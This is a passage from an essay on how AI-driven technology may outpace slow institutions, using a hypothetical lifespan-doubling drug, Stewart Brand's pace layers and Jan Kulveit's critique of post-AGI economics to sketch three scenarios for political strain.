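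These are good objections when a step is slow because nobody has built a machine to do it, but elections and jury trials are slow because people have decided that humans should carry them out. A government could remove the bottleneck by letting AI approve drugs or decide lawsuits, but that would be one of the largest institutional changes in modern history. So when a technology needs an institution's permission, the institution can keep its old pace only by holding the technology back.

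Harmful uses of AI often don't need anyone's permission. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, warns that weak links may speed up AI's risks while slowing its benefits. People have to improve nearly every link in a chain to get the benefits, but breaking one link can do great damage. For example, a criminal with an AI that is superhuman only at programming could hack the financial system.

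### One drug that doubles lifespan

Technology can also disrupt institutions that had no part in approving it. Suppose the imaginary drug halves the speed of ageing, so that people who take it from birth live to 150, the lifespan Amodei forecasts, instead of about 75.

A regulator would have to approve the drug first. To do so within a few years, it would have to accept a biomarker instead of survival as evidence of benefit, which would already change how it works. If it refused, patients who could afford the trip would go to any country that had approved the drug.

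Amodei considers the consequences only for pensions and health costs, but simple arithmetic shows that the drug would affect much more. The table assumes that people start work at 20 and marry and have children at 30, and that judges join a nine-member court at 50 and serve until they die.

| Unchanged rule or custom | With lives of 75 years | With lives of 150 years |
|---|---|---|
| Pension from age 65 | 45 years of work pay for 10 years of pension | 45 years of work pay for 85 years of pension |
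| Children inherit when a parent dies | At 45 | At 120 |
| Marriage until death | 45 years | 120 years |
| Judges serve for life | A vacancy about every 3 years | A vacancy about every 11 years |

Amodei's hopes for Social Security and Medicare rest partly on the ratio of working-age to retired people, which he says "will change drastically". If the pension age stayed fixed, that ratio would fall. To restore the old balance between work and pension, people in this example would have to retire at about 126. His prediction therefore seems to assume that legislators will raise the pension age a lot, although he doesn't say so. He gives a second reason in a footnote. He has heard that even an extra 0.5 to 1 percentage point of annual productivity growth would transform the projections for these programmes, and he thinks AI could bring much more than that.

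Later retirement would fix the pension system but slow promotions. If people hold senior posts twice as long, those posts open up half as often, and a capable 50-year-old may wait decades for one. People would also inherit family money too late for it to help them buy a first home, even if inheritance law stayed the same.

Longer lives could change marriage even if attitudes stayed the same. If each couple had a 1% chance of divorcing in any year, about 36% of marriages would end in divorce within 45 years, and about 70% within 120. Real couples don't face the same risk every year, but promising to stay married until death would still be a much bigger commitment if death were 120 years away.

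The American Supreme Court has nine judges who can serve for life. If a vacancy came only every 11 years, many presidents would never appoint a judge, and the fight over each appointment would be much more bitter. Dictators are a worse problem because they often abolish term limits, so a country may have to wait for its ruler to die before it can change. Franco ruled Spain until his death in 1975, and the country held free elections within two years.

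The drug would therefore make some slow domains even slower. Courts, dictatorships and much of culture change when older people die and younger ones replace them, and the drug would delay that.

Most of this would take a long time. Someone who was 65 when the drug arrived, and would have died at 75, would live to 85. Nobody would reach 150 on it for a century and a half, unless later treatments reversed ageing. A legislature could spend 20 years on pension reform and still finish before most of the problem arrived. A forecast that politics would stay ordinary for the first decade could therefore be right, even with a drug this important.

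Expectations would change well before anyone had lived unusually long, so the drug's early effects would depend on what people believed about it. An insurer that had promised people an income for life would have to raise its cost estimate, perhaps to double, as soon as it believed the drug worked. Young people who expected to live past 100 might put off marriage or children within a few years.

### Pace layers: slowness as a strength

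The American writer Stewart Brand thinks a healthy civilization needs parts that move at different speeds. *Pace Layering*, which he adapted from his 1999 book *The Clock of the Long Now*, lists six layers from fastest to slowest: fashion and art, commerce, infrastructure, governance, culture and nature. The fast layers try new things, and the slow ones keep the civilization stable. For instance, a thousand start-ups can fail in a year without much harm because the courts keep enforcing contracts.

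Ogburn treated a lag as a fault that hurts people until somebody fixes it. Brand makes the best case that slow institutions can be doing their job. If Congress had rewritten the law for every new technology since 1990, businesses and families would have struggled to plan. The Interval's *Pace Layers Thinking*, about a talk Brand gave with the forecaster Paul Saffo, adds that conflict between layers helps keep the whole system balanced. Saffo calls this "constructive turbulence".

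But in Brand's account, the fast layers also change the slow ones. In a passage quoted in *Traction Heroes Ep. 39* (2026), he writes that fast parts teach slow ones "by accrued innovation and occasional revolution", and that slow parts control fast ones "by constraint and constancy". A lasting difference in speed therefore depends on influence in both directions, and it can include political change faster than what most people would consider the usual pace, even an occasional revolution.

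Brand's evidence comes from systems that lasted. He writes in the opening of his article, as reproduced in *Pace Layering*, that all civilizations suffer shocks and only those that absorb them survive. The survivors are therefore a poor guide to the odds that a civilization will survive an unfamiliar shock. His layers also don't indicate how large a difference in speed a society can tolerate, and although commerce has always moved faster than government, a tenfold acceleration would be new.

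A compressed century of biology would also upset the order of the layers. Ageing belongs to nature, the slowest layer, on which all the others rest. Pension laws and marriage customs could change slowly partly because human lifespans did. If a drug doubled lifespans, nature would be changing faster than government.

### Economics "as if nothing ever happens"

In *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens*, Jan Kulveit, who also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*, argues that many economists assume, without noticing, that society stays the same. When they write about a world with AI at least as capable as people, he says, they change a few numbers and leave the basic structure of the economy alone.

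One of Kulveit's examples is property. Economists usually assume that people keep what they own, but ownership often amounts to an entry in a database, which a government backs with force if necessary. Assuming that property will be secure in 2050 therefore means assuming something about who will govern then. Economists also tend to take people's wants as given, yet parents can easily change what a five-year-old wants, and he thinks AI might one day be able to do the same to adults.

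He also criticizes the argument from comparative advantage, which Amodei used in 2024. The argument assumes that even a superior AI has to choose how to spend its time, but an AI company can start another copy, so the AI's time costs only as much as running that copy. People might then still have a comparative advantage at some task, but at a wage thousands of times lower than today's minimum, which nobody could live on.

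To illustrate the danger, Kulveit imagines an analysis that ignores ten questions, any of which could reverse its conclusion, and gives the usual assumption a 60% chance of being right on each. All ten assumptions would then be right only 0.6% of the time (0.6¹⁰). The 60% is invented, and the multiplication treats the questions as independent. At 90% each, the result would be 35%, or higher if the assumptions tend to hold together, as stable government and secure property do. The calculation is a good warning against relying on many unstated assumptions, but it can't show that any particular forecast is wrong.

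One reader asked for a clear case of a model whose conclusion fails once its hidden assumptions change, and doubted that such changes would affect forecasts of explosive growth. Kulveit named works by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Philip Trammell, but left most of the detailed criticism to an AI model's analysis, which he partly endorsed. His general charge is more convincing than his case against either economist.

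Another commenter, an economist, suggested that the habit comes from publishing incentives rather than thoughtlessness. Journals readily publish small changes to familiar models, but papers on AI that transforms the economy are very hard to publish, so even economists who know the usual assumptions may fail have a professional reason to keep them.

Kulveit doesn't object to a narrow model if its limits are clear. Jones and Tonetti largely meet this standard, since they state their assumptions and call their simulations "inherently speculative". But it would be a mistake to cite their 2.5% growth rate as a reason to expect calm politics, because their model doesn't cover politics. Amodei's remark about pensions is closer to what Kulveit objects to. Amodei may well have expected a much higher pension age, but he leaves readers to work out that his forecast probably needs one.

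### Slower technology, changed institutions or growing strain

Three main things can happen when technology moves much faster than the institutions around it, and one technology can produce all three in different places.

**Institutions slow the technology.** This happens when people need permission to use something, the authority can enforce a refusal, and the public will tolerate the wait. Medicines and nuclear power usually meet these conditions. AI models could keep improving quickly in the laboratory while daily life changed little, as happened in some licensed professions up to 2026. Politics might well stay calm, but largely because the promised changes hadn't reached people. Institutions become less able to slow the technology if a rival country approves it, or if voters can see that people are dying because of the delay.

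**The technology forces institutions to change.** This happens only if delay hurts people with influence and somebody is able to act. A deadline helps, as it did when the EU amended its AI Act days before the high-risk duties were due to begin. Existing authority also helps, such as the American government's power over chip exports. A pension fund heading for bankruptcy in a known year would create both a deadline and millions of angry voters. The technology can then stay fast, but the institutions move faster than usual.

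**Strain accumulates.** In this scenario, fast technology and slow institutions coexist for a while. The technology spreads without anyone's permission, its harms arrive late or fall on people with little power, and the people who could change the rules benefit from the existing ones. Injured American workers waited about half a century for compensation laws. Judges with life tenure could serve for decades longer before enough politicians agreed to limit their terms.

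How long the strain can build is the hardest part to predict. English farm workers rioted about 20 years after threshing machines came into serious use. If that delay depends on the amount of technological change, a tenfold acceleration would cut it to about two years. If it depends more on how long people have gone without work, or how long they take to organize, it would shrink much less. Nobody has a good way to tell in advance which matters more.

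Approval rules could delay a cure without delaying job losses and cyberattacks, which need no regulator's approval. People would then experience the harms of AI before most of its benefits, and have good reason to be angry at both the companies and the government. A slower transition would ease this problem. In slides accompanying his essay, Jones says that changes taking 30 years instead of 5 could still be very large, and that governments should use the extra years to prepare for inequality and AI's risks. The United States would have seven or eight presidential elections in 30 years to make these preparations, compared with one or two in five years.
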